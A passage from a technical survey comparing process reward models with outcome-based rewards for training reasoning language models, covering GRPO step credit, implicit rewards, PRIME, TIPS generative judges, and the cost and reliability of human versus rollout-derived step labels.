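*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also proves a result about step rewards that developers derive from outcomes. Rewarding progress, measured against any fixed policy, leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas rewarding value can favor a worse one. Suppose one route has values of 0.9 and 0.9 after its two steps and ends with a reward of 0.9, while another has values of 0.5 and 1.0 and ends with a reward of 1.0. The first route has the higher total value, 1.8 to 1.5, but the second has the higher total progress, because total progress is the final reward minus a starting value that both routes share. In one case the paper constructs, rewarding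 value leads to a policy that scores at least a third of a point below the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Outcome-trained models as judges of steps

Even someone who wants a model to judge individual steps may not need to train one for that purpose. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained to solve problems with outcome rewards also learn to find mistakes. They used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions, some correct and some containing an error that the model must locate. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on the two groups, so a model cannot do well by approving everything.

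| Model | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | reasoning model, prompted to judge | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning model, prompted to judge | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | trained PRM | 78.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | trained to imitate R1, prompted to judge | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | trained PRM | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | general model, prompted to judge | 49.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | trained PRM | 31.5 |

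Two reasoning models with no PRM training beat every trained PRM in the comparison. One of them, QwQ-32B, has fewer than half the parameters of the best PRM, so size doesn't explain the result. But the reasoning models wrote out their checking at length, while the discriminative PRMs gave scores directly. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of outcome training from the effect of using more computation on each judgment. R1 was also fine-tuned on example solutions, so its result can't be credited to outcome rewards alone, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained only by imitation, came close to the best PRM.

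Feng and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from a training run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics with outcome rewards and tested it along the way. Its accuracy and its ProcessBench scores rose together, though on grade-school and MATH problems the ProcessBench scores rose sharply within the first 80 updates, ahead of accuracy. Some of that early jump might come from the model learning to follow the judging instructions rather than learning to find errors, and the experiment does not separate the two.

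They also found that R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly on problems it could solve and 69% on problems it could not. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 73% and 31%. The association between solving and judging is statistically significant overall, but harder problems are presumably harder both to solve and to judge, so the association alone does not show that one skill produces the other.

Feng and colleagues then used the 72-billion-parameter PRM to choose among solutions from QwQ-32B and R1 on three competitions. With 64 solutions per question, it was as accurate as majority voting for both models on all three. With eight solutions from QwQ-32B, it did better than voting on one competition and worse on the other two. When QwQ-32B judged its own 32 solutions, it beat voting by 90.0% to 86.7% on AIME 2024, by 80.0% to 76.7% on AIME 2025, and by 88.9% to 83.3% on a Chinese olympiad. Each gain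 is one more question answered correctly. A better verifier could still improve on this, because on AIME 2025 at least one of QwQ-32B's 64 solutions was right for 93.3% of the questions, but the one it chose was right for 80.0%.

Self-judgment did worst on the hardest problems. Feng and colleagues list twelve that QwQ-32B rarely or never solved. Across these, the model approved 174 of its own solutions, and six (3.4%) were right, compared with 2.3% for solutions picked at random from the same set. On one olympiad problem it approved 55 of 64 solutions, of which two were right. R1 did better on that problem, with ten right out of 39 approved. Outcome training can thus produce a good judge of solutions to problems the model can solve, but on problems it rarely or never solves, where a verifier would be most useful, its approval was a poor guide to whether a solution was right.

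### Where the outcome gives too little signal

The successes of outcome training depend on checkable answers. DeepSeek's roughly 80,000 reasoning questions, drawn from mathematics, programming, science and logic, could all be checked automatically. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. For tasks such as writing, they relied on human-annotated examples and did only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, still found reliable rewards hard to obtain for open-ended tasks and for agents. This difficulty limits the case for outcome rewards but doesn't favor PRMs, because someone who can't judge whether an essay succeeded may also struggle to judge whether its third paragraph was a good step.

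A perfect answer check can also misdirect training. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) examined two reasoning models' solutions by having the models continue from the same reasoning. As in *Save the Good Prefix*, many wrong solutions contained good reasoning that an outcome reward would penalize. Some right answers, especially after short reasoning, were guesses from inconclusive arguments, and an outcome reward would reinforce these guesses.

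A group in which every attempt fails gives the policy no training signal, and such groups quickly become common as questions get harder. With DeepSeek's groups of 16, a policy that solves a question 10% of the time fails all 16 attempts about 19% of the time. At a 1% success rate, this happens 85% of the time, and at 0.1%, 98%. Developers can sample more attempts, but the number needed grows as the success rate falls. Starting from a model that already succeeds sometimes also helps. Guo and colleagues found that their method brought no meaningful gains on AIME with their own models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as responses grew longer. A 32-billion-parameter model improved to 47.0% on AIME 2024, but the same base model reached 72.6% when trained to imitate R1's solutions.

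VeriGate falls back on a PRM when every attempt in a group is wrong. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a remedy that keeps the outcome reward and changes the questions. They used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which never managed to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Ordinary outcome training failed, as expected, and so did two methods that estimate each step's contribution from rollouts, including the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues. Every rollout failed, so there was no progress to reward.

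Prakash and Buvanesh next gave the progress method stronger provers, which solved the hard graphs about 65% and 85% of the time. These provers produced a nonzero step signal in roughly half the cases or more, but the policy still failed and often repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the policy they were meant to guide. Training succeeded when they made half the training set easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes. The policy learned to solve these from outcome rewards and eventually solved the hard graphs too, with no change to the algorithm.

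The choice of easier graphs mattered. When they had only two branches, the policy learned to try two and then commit to an answer. When their paths had two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Neither habit carried over to the hard graphs. The experiment did not include a PRM trained on step labels, which could give credit for a sound step even if no rollout succeeded. It therefore doesn't show whether VeriGate's approach would have worked here. Prakash and Buvanesh could also generate easier graphs of any shape, but many hard problems have no easier version that teaches the same skill.

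## The case for getting step credit without step labels

On the third view, step-level credit is useful, but nobody has to label steps to get it. Outcome labels on many similar solutions can often show where a solution went wrong, even though a single outcome label can't. If most attempts containing 3x − 10 = 19 fail and most containing 3x − 2 = 19 succeed, comparing them points to the step that matters. The survey by Zheng and colleagues lists a family of PRMs that infer step rewards from outcomes or other indirect signals. The simplest way to make the comparison doesn't require a reward model.

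### Step credit inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO often assigns step credit, even though it gives every token in a response the same advantage. When several responses to a question begin with exactly the same tokens, the GRPO update equals one that gives the shared opening its own reward, the average outcome of those responses. That average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the opening's value from a small sample.

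In the earlier group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose the right answer and one wrong answer both open with 3x − 6 + 4 = 19, then the right one continues with 3x − 2 = 19 and the wrong one with 3x − 10 = 19. The shared line enters the update twice, once at +1.73 and once at −0.58, for a total of +1.15. A step-level method would average the two answers' outcomes to get 0.5, which gives an advantage of about +0.58, and apply that to both copies of the line, for the same total. The correct expansion becomes more likely even though one attempt that used it failed, while the mistaken line, 3x − 10 = 19, gets the full −0.58.

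The proof assumes that the loss weights every token in the group equally. Common training software does this, but the original GRPO first averages the loss within each response. The proof also assumes one update per batch of responses. If no two responses share an opening, the hidden step reward is just the outcome reward.

When Sullivan and Koller trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 99.8% of groups of six responses had some overlap, as did every group of 36, though two responses count as overlapping even if they share only their first token. The shared portion of each response grew sharply as training converged. Still, two long chains of thought can make the same algebraic step in different words, and GRPO then treats them as unrelated. Everything after the last shared token gets ordinary outcome credit.

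The analysis also exposed a flaw in GRPO. An opening shared by three responses counts three times, which can work against the best answer. Suppose three of six responses share an opening and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The opening's average of 0.33 is below the group's 0.42, so training makes it less likely, with triple weight, even though it led to the only full success. Sullivan and Koller correct this by dividing each token's contribution by the number of responses that share it. Across five mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen model trained this way averaged 55.8% in one setting and 57.4% in another, compared with 48.4% and 53.9% under ordinary GRPO. The model had scored 51.8% before training, so ordinary GRPO had made it worse in the first setting and was a weak baseline there. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the correction added 1.6 points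 in one setting and lost 0.2 in the other. Sullivan and Koller question whether GRPO needs explicit step-level advantages, such as those that GiGPO adds for agents, but experiments on models this small can't settle that.

### Implicit process rewards

A trained model can do what GRPO's exact matching can't, and recognize the same mistake in different words. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a model on outcome labels alone and then calculate step rewards from its probabilities. They start with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as a reference (π_ref) and train the other (π). The score for a whole solution y is

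r(y) = β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model would write that solution and β is a constant that sets the scale. In the version closest to an ordinary ORM, the logistic function turns r(y) into a predicted chance that the final answer is right, and the usual cross-entropy loss compares this prediction with the outcome label. Training thus makes right solutions more likely under π than under the reference, and wrong ones less likely.

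The step rewards follow from the way language models assign probabilities. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the score splits exactly into one term per step:

rₜ = β log [ π(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁) / π_ref(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ]

r(y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Here is a three-step version of the faulty algebra, with invented probabilities and β = 1:

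| Step | Reference model | Trained model | Ratio | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x − 6 + 4 = 19 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | +0.18 |
| 3x − 10 = 19 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| x = 29/3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Whole solution | 0.08 | 0.018 | 0.225 | −1.49 |

The mistake gets the largest penalty. The three rewards add up to the outcome score, apart from rounding, and a score of −1.49 means an 18% predicted chance that the answer is right.

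The sum doesn't guarantee that, however. Three rewards of about −0.50 each would give the same total and the same loss. Training on any one solution also pushes every step reward equally, because the loss depends only on their sum. To single out the second line, the model needs to learn from other solutions, such as correct ones that contain the first line but not the second.

Yuan and colleagues support the split with a theorem about the running total of step rewards:

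r₁ + … + rₜ = β log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ]

The expectation E covers all the ways the reference model might finish the solution from step t. The right-hand side is a soft average of the finished solutions' scores, between their mean and their maximum. With β = 1 and two equally likely endings that score +1 and −1, it comes to 0.43. The running total therefore behaves like a value, and each step reward behaves like progress. But the formula uses the trained model's own scores, and the identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. If the model misjudges outcomes, its step rewards carry the same errors.

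Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each and tested best-of-N selection on MATH with three generators. Their best version averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for a PRM they trained on Monte Carlo labels from the same data. The cross-entropy version averaged 48.4%, and the Monte Carlo PRM took about 39 times as much computation to build, mostly because of its rollouts. Further training on Monte Carlo step labels brought no improvement, though they warn that those labels were noisy. Choosing solutions by the untrained reference model's own probabilities already gave 45.8%, so some of the performance did not come from outcome training.

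### PRIME

The DeepSeek team's complaint about PRMs was partly that they need constant retraining to keep up with the policy. An implicit PRM makes this cheap, because it learns from the same outcome checks that already reward the policy. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built a training method on that idea, called PRIME. Each round goes as follows:

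1. The policy writes four responses to each question, and a rule checks the results.
2. A filter removes questions that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The implicit PRM scores every token in the remaining responses.
4. The outcome checks update the implicit PRM.
5. The algorithm computes an advantage for each token and updates the policy.

Each token's advantage has two parts. The first is the response's outcome minus the average outcome of the other three responses. The second is the sum of the implicit rewards from that token to the end of the response, each minus a similar baseline. A token early in a good passage can therefore get more credit than one that begins a bad passage in the same response.

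Cui and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. After 240 updates, PRIME reached 41.0% and the same algorithm with outcome rewards alone reached 36.9%. During training, PRIME matched the outcome-only run's reward in 2.5 times fewer updates, and its final reward was 6.9% higher.

The comparison is better evidence that PRIME learns faster than that it reaches a higher final score. PRIME reached 43.9% after 592 updates, but the results include no outcome-only run of that length. The 4.1-point lead at one checkpoint could also partly reflect timing, because PRIME's progress was uneven. It averaged 36.8% after 80 updates and 36.5% after 160, then gained 4.5 points in the next 80. Nor does the result establish that the implicit PRM located mistakes, since dense rewards can speed up training by favoring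 text that resembles successful solutions, even if they rarely identify the faulty line.

### Letting the weakest step carry the label

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, criticize implicit rewards because training treats every step of a solution alike. Their alternative, learnable credit assignment, assumes that a solution is correct only if every step is. A single bad step is then enough to explain a "wrong" label, so the label should be attributed to the step that looks worst.

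Their PRM estimates, after each step, the probability pₜ that the solution so far contains an error. High scores are therefore bad here. A weighted sum turns these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

p = Σₜ wₜ pₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

A small α puts nearly all the weight on the highest estimate, and a large α approaches a plain average. For example, if the estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, then α = 0.2 gives weights of about 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95 and a prediction of 0.87. With α = 1, the weights are 0.23, 0.26 and 0.51, and the prediction is 0.54. If the solution is wrong, training raises the estimates in proportion to their weights, so with α = 0.2 about 95% of the increase goes to the third. If the solution is right, training lowers the estimates, and most of the decrease goes to the third, which was a false alarm.

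Taking the maximum failed, although it follows the assumption more literally than the weighted sum does. The last estimate covers the entire solution, so a model can predict every outcome label from that estimate alone. The PRM that Jia and colleagues trained this way gave error probabilities near zero until the final step, where they jumped. The weighted sum discourages this by giving every step some influence on the prediction.

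Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, only the true step labels minimize the expected loss. The proof requires that correct openings appear in right solutions often enough relative to wrong ones. That condition fails on a problem the policy never solves, because correct openings then appear only in wrong solutions and outcome labels cannot show that they are correct.

On ProcessBench, the method reached an average F1 of 64.31 with a 4-billion-parameter model, close to the score of the same model trained on full step labels. But its training labels came from PRM800K, where people had checked the steps. Jia and colleagues marked a solution wrong if a labeler had found an error anywhere, then discarded the error's location, so making labels this way saves little work over labeling each step.

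To test the effect of flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer, they also replaced 20% of the correct solutions with ones that contained errors, while keeping the "correct" labels. The score fell only to 61.95.

Using only final-answer labels, the method scored 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 37.6 with a 3-billion-parameter one. Implicit PRMs trained on the same solutions scored 32.5 and 30.9, so the weakest-link rule helped. The gap between 40.2 and 64.31 has several possible causes, because the labels, base models and training solutions all differed. Judging by the noise test, solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning probably explain only a small part of it.

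When a model backtracks, a step can be wrong without spoiling the answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* therefore gives each step two probabilities, one of breaking a valid solution and one of repairing a broken one. Suppose the solution has a 0.2 chance of being valid after a mistake, and the next step has a 0.05 chance of breaking it and a 0.9 chance of repairing it. The new chance is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.91. An outcome label trains the last of these estimates and, because each estimate is calculated from the one before, all the earlier ones too. The method still uses human step labels, though only a fifth of PRM800K, and adds three outcome-labeled solutions for each step-labeled one. Jia and colleagues suggest deleting retracted passages before scoring instead, but report no experiment on this.

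### Judges that reason about the steps

All the reward models so far output numbers directly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a generative verifier. Its method, TIPS, gives a model a problem and a finished solution and samples several judgments. Each judgment contains free-form reasoning, a 1 or 0 for every step, and a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. GRPO then applies the resulting advantage to the entire judgment, including the reasoning and the step labels.

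In the faulty algebra example, a judgment that includes the correct sum, −6 + 4 = −2, will reject x = 29/3, while one based on a less careful check may accept it. Careful checking tends to produce correct verdicts, so rewarding correct verdicts should make careful checking more common.

Fan and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models on 3,200 solutions. One is an "instruct" model, tuned to follow instructions, and the other is a "thinking" model, which writes long reasoning before it answers. They compared them with other judges on ProcessBench:

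| Judge | Labels used to train it as a judge | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | none, prompted | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4B thinking | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | none, prompted | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | none, prompted | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and model-written step labels | 78.3 |
| TIPS, 4B instruct | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| 4B instruct before TIPS | none, prompted | 63.8 |
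| 4B thinking before TIPS | none, prompted | 60.3 |
| AutoPSV, 4B instruct | 197,000 outcomes | 45.3 |
| Implicit PRM, 4B instruct | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |

The last two rows weaken the earlier case for deriving step credit from outcomes. AutoPSV trains a model to predict outcomes and derives step labels from its predictions. AutoPSV and the implicit PRM used about 60 times as much data as TIPS, but both were far worse at locating errors than the same 4B instruct model with prompting alone. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives provisional step labels from outcomes and allows for errors in them. It did somewhat better, but its average of 53.0 is also below the prompted model's 63.8.

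Most of the gain from TIPS depended on the written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues asked the instruct model for labels without reasoning, training raised its F1 by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. They also trained that model to solve problems, with rewards for right answers, and its score as a judge fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Training a model to solve problems evidently does not always make it a better judge, although Feng and colleagues had seen both abilities improve together in a base model.

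The thinking model's 24.9-point gain may overstate how much it learned about finding errors. It started with a lower score than the instruct model, although it is the stronger problem solver, so some of the gain may have come from learning to do the judging task as instructed. Two annotators read the instruct model's feedback on 60 solutions and found that it located the first error in 47 and explained it correctly in 38.

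Getting better at finding errors barely helped the thinking model choose answers. With eight solutions per problem, its choices were right 72.8% of the time before TIPS and 73.3% after. Majority voting got 67.8%, and a perfect judge would have got 78.1%. TIPS also reduces the labeling needed but uses more computation for each judgment. The instruct model wrote about 1,800 tokens per judgment, compared with 48 when it gave only labels.

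### When outcomes say little about steps

Fan and colleagues offer a theorem on why the transfer from verdicts to steps should work. Measured in bits, the information that the reasoning contains about which steps are correct is at least

H(outcome) − H(verdict error) − H(outcome, given the step labels)

where H measures uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain the outcome is before the model reasons, the second reflects how often its verdict is wrong, and the third is how uncertain the outcome would remain if the true step labels were known. Suppose the outcome starts as an even bet, the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels would predict the outcome with 5% error. The bound is then 1 − 0.47 − 0.29, or about 0.24 bits. Finding one bad step among ten takes about 3.3 bits. Even reasoning that said only "this answer is wrong" would carry some information about the steps,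 so the theorem does not guarantee that the model locates the error.

In one of Fan and colleagues' runs, an older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. It had apparently learned to reach verdicts without checking carefully. A version first trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept improving at both. TIPS therefore seems to strengthen the checking a model already does, and developers without step labels could easily miss when that checking starts to get worse. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter.

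Every method here also needs outcomes that someone can check. (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) aims to remove that requirement too.) On questions where every attempt fails, GRPO's hidden step rewards are all zero, and PRIME's filter is designed to discard questions that are too hard. TIPS can still give reward on such questions, because it rewards the judge's verdict rather than the policy's answer, and "wrong" can be the right verdict. In principle, its judges could supply partial credit within failed attempts, as the PRM does in VeriGate, but Fan and colleagues tested them only on finding errors and choosing solutions, not on rewarding a policy.

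The link between outcomes and steps is even looser when a model acts as an agent. An agent can fail because it never ran a necessary search, even if every action it took was reasonable, so a failed run may contain no faulty step. On AgentProcessBench, which tests how well judges assess agents' actions, TIPS raised the accuracy of locating the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models, but the best of them still found it only 49.1% of the time.

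## What step labels cost, and what the cheaper ones measure

The main argument for avoiding step labels is their price, but nobody seems to have published a figure. Researchers have reported how much work the labels took and how much of it they had to discard, which shows where the cost comes from. Because of that cost, many PRMs since 2023 have learned from labels generated by a language model. These are much cheaper, but the most common kind doesn't measure whether a step is correct.

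### What labelers have to do

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions for PRM800K, then trained on about 800,000 of those labels, covering 75,000 solutions. The remaining quarter came from checks on the labelers and from solutions that the labelers could not finish.

Labelers rated each line of a solution as positive, neutral or negative. The neutral rating let the team decide later whether to count doubtful steps as right or wrong.

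Before the main phase, each candidate labeler labeled 30 solutions in which researchers had already marked the errors. Only candidates who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. Each later round mixed another 10 to 20 such solutions into the ordinary work. The team used the results to drop labelers whose work had gotten worse and to write training material on common mistakes.

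The first design of the task also wasted effort. Labelers rated several alternative next steps at each point in a solution, and could write their own if all of them were wrong. The alternatives were often repetitive, and labelers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. The team kept these labels, about 5% of the dataset, but then had labelers work through one finished solution and stop at the first error.

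Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake in a model's solution, given the problem and a reference solution. A major mistake was a step that states something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. This single judgment labels every step in a solution, so 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 labels.

Even this simpler task was hard to staff. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a qualifying test, which required three correct judgments out of four. The team then had 20% of the training problems labeled twice and removed four annotators who agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time. Those four had produced 21% of the data. The team had also wanted annotators to correct each wrong step, but gave up because it could not explain the task precisely enough.

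The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. Most of the training solutions came from problems the model usually got wrong, and a wrong answer often has a clear-cut mistake behind it. For the final evaluation, annotators judged solutions whose answers were right, and they agreed on whether the reasoning was sound 87% of the time. That sounds similar, but nearly all of these solutions passed, so two people passing solutions at random at the same rate would have agreed about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.915 for the training labels and only 0.34 for the evaluation. (The first figure is slightly flattering, because the team had used the same problems to remove unreliable annotators.)

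The low kappa matters because catching trace errors is a main reason to pay for step labels. Quality checks that use wrong answers, where annotators agree on mistakes more easily, may overstate how reliable human labels are on trace errors. Uesato and colleagues print five randomly chosen trace errors and consider one of them a correct solution that an annotator had rejected because it contained a blank line.

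Uesato and colleagues give no price per label, saying only that DeepMind's policy was to pay at least the local living wage. No price or average time per step label seems to be available for medicine, law or science either. For mathematics, the public PRM800K files record how long labelers spent on each solution. In the example that accompanies the files, a labeler took 278 seconds to rate seven candidate steps, or about 40 seconds each. At that pace, a million labels would take about 11,000 hours. This is only one example, but anyone could calculate the average from the files.

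### Choosing which solutions to label

Labeling fewer, better-chosen solutions can reduce the cost. Most solutions add little to a PRM's training because it already scores them correctly. Active learning selects the ones that the current model is likely to score incorrectly. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues selected wrong solutions that the latest PRM scored highly, because each contains a mistake that the PRM failed to detect. They labeled in ten rounds, retraining the PRM after each one and using it to choose the next batch.

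"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimates that choosing mostly convincing solutions with wrong answers makes each label worth about 2.6 ordinary ones. If that holds, 800,000 well-chosen labels are as useful as about two million random ones. The estimate comes from experiments with small models, in which the paper's large PRM provided the labels. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the most convincing solutions with wrong answers made up 80% of the training examples. The experiments compared how quickly accuracy rose with the amount of data, with and without this selection.

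No one measured the saving with human labelers. Fewer labels may not mean fewer hours of work, because convincing mistakes presumably take people longer to find. Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the small PRM between rounds, as they had in the real collection, but training became unstable and the results did not improve. The method also needs an answer key to identify the wrong solutions.

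### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human step labels with Monte Carlo labels. To produce them, a language model continues the solution several times from each step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. A soft label is the fraction of these continuations, or rollouts, that reach the known answer, while a hard label marks the step correct if at least one does.

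Reinforcement learning with a PRM trained on such labels, which don't require anyone to read the steps, raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. The score reached 43.5% when the PRM also chose among the model's solutions.

The method replaces labor with computation, and the amount of computation grows quickly with length. Take a solution of 20 equally long steps, with eight rollouts after each. A rollout from step 1 has to write the other 19 steps, a rollout from step 2 has to write 18, and so on down to none after the last step. That makes 190 steps, and with eight rollouts each, 1,520. The model therefore generates 76 times as much text as the original solution contained. In general, with M steps and k rollouts, the multiple is

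k × (M − 1) / 2

For a chain of thought with 200 steps, it would be 796. The amount of text generated to label a solution grows with the square of the solution's length, because a longer solution has more steps to label and more text to write from each one.

### Searching for the first error

Luo and colleagues reduced the computation needed with a method called OmegaPRM. Training usually needs labels only up to the first error, so they look for that error by binary search. The model continues the solution several times from its midpoint. If any rollout succeeds, they assume the first half is sound and search the second half. If all of them fail, they search the first half.

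Suppose the first error in the 20-step solution is at step 13. The search first tries rollouts after step 10, and some succeed. It then tries step 15 and step 13, where all rollouts fail, and finally step 12, where some succeed, so step 13 is the first error. Rollouts from these four points have 10, 5, 7 and 8 steps left to write, a total of 30. With eight rollouts from each point, the model generates 240 steps, which is 12 times the length of the original solution, instead of 76 times.

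OmegaPRM reduces the computation per label further by reusing its rollouts. Each rollout is another solution to the same problem, so if it ends in a wrong answer, the method can search it for a first error too. It prefers wrong rollouts that began from a point where most rollouts succeed, because the model should have been able to avoid those mistakes. This applies the active-learning idea from PRM800K without human labelers. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 when they ran rollouts after every step. Many of the 15 million labels come from solutions to the same problem that share an opening, so they are less varied than the same number of labels on separate solutions would be.

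Binary search also makes misleading rollouts more damaging. A misleading result would spoil only one label if every step had its own rollouts, but here it sends the search into the wrong half of the solution. If the model makes a mistake in step 5 but repairs it in one rollout from step 10, the search treats steps 1 to 10 as correct and never returns to them.

Luo and colleagues still got good results with a PRM trained on OmegaPRM labels. They used its scores to weight a vote among 64 solutions from a Gemini model, and 69.4% of the chosen answers on MATH were right. Weighting by a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%, and an unweighted vote gave 67.2%. Part of that advantage may come from training on Gemini's own solutions, since the solutions in PRM800K came from an OpenAI model.

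Rollouts also avoid one of DeepSeek's objections to PRMs, that a step is hard to define. A model can continue from any point, so Luo and colleagues cut solutions into about 16 pieces by length rather than by meaning. This works because a rollout label estimates how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from a given point, so the text before that point doesn't need to be a claim that is true or false.

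### A chance of finishing is not correctness

The drawback of that flexibility is that a step's label depends on the model's ability as well as on the step. Suppose a step is correct, but the rest of the problem is so hard that the model finishes it successfully only 10% of the time. All eight rollouts will then fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the correct step will be labeled "incorrect".

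Running more rollouts doesn't solve the problem, because a wrong step also gets more chances to be repaired. The table uses hard labels:

| Step | Success rate of each rollout | Marked correct with 8 rollouts | Marked correct with 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, on a hard problem | 10% | 57% | 97% |
| Wrong, but sometimes repaired | 5% | 34% | 81% |

With four times the computation, the correct step is almost always labelled correct, but the wrong step usually is too. A stricter rule, such as requiring half the rollouts to succeed, would reject both steps. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one success in eight upwards and found that PRMs got worse as the threshold rose.

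Researchers also disagree on whether to use hard or soft labels. Luo and colleagues found that PRMs trained on soft labels were 70.1% accurate on individual steps, compared with 63.3% for those trained on hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference on unfiltered data, but hard labels worked clearly better once they had removed doubtful examples. They argue that a soft label of 0.3 on a correct step blurs the distinction between correct and incorrect steps.

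*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared rollout labels with human labels for the same steps in PRM800K. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven Qwen models wrote the rollouts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The model with 32 billion parameters reached 63% agreement, and a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 66%. A stronger model is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct step, but it is also more likely to reach it from a wrong step, because it repairs more mistakes.

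Both kinds of error carried over to a PRM trained on these labels. One solution in the paper treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37, and the PRM gave that step 88.9 out of 100. In another solution, the PRM gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

### People, judges and rollouts compared

A language model can also label steps by reading them. An LLM judge like this needs no rollouts, and its label is at least meant to describe the step itself. Zhang and colleagues compared all three sources of labels by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tested each PRM on finding errors in ProcessBench and on choosing among eight solutions.

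| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, grade-school problems | F1, hardest olympiad set | Average F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

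Training on human labels produced the PRM that was best at finding errors, and it took the least data. Rollout labels did best on grade-school problems and worst on olympiad problems, as expected if they measure the chance of reaching the right answer. A model usually succeeds from a correct step on an easy problem, so success is a good sign that the step is correct, but on hard problems it often fails even from a correct step. The PRM trained on the new rollout data seems to have learned this pattern, because it reported errors in 46% of the error-free solutions in the hardest set. The PRM trained on the judge's labels for the same training solutions did so in 5%.

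In the last column, the sources fall in almost the opposite order. The differences there are small, and a majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all four PRMs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to trace errors, because a PRM can lose points for correctly rejecting a solution that has a bad step but a right answer. They also tested PRMs on 259 solutions from the hardest set that contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. The PRM trained on human labels caught 28.2% of these errors. The one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data caught only 1.2%, although a test of answer choice alone would have favored it.

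Only the judge's labels and the new rollout labels are for the same solutions. The human labels are for solutions written by a different model, so some of their advantage might come from the solutions. However, the human labels covered only MATH problems, and the PRM trained on them was still the best on the harder olympiad sets.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. Their consensus filter keeps a solution only if the rollout labels and the judge's labels put the first error at the same step. The filter discarded about 60% of the 860,000 samples. The PRM trained on the rest was far better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

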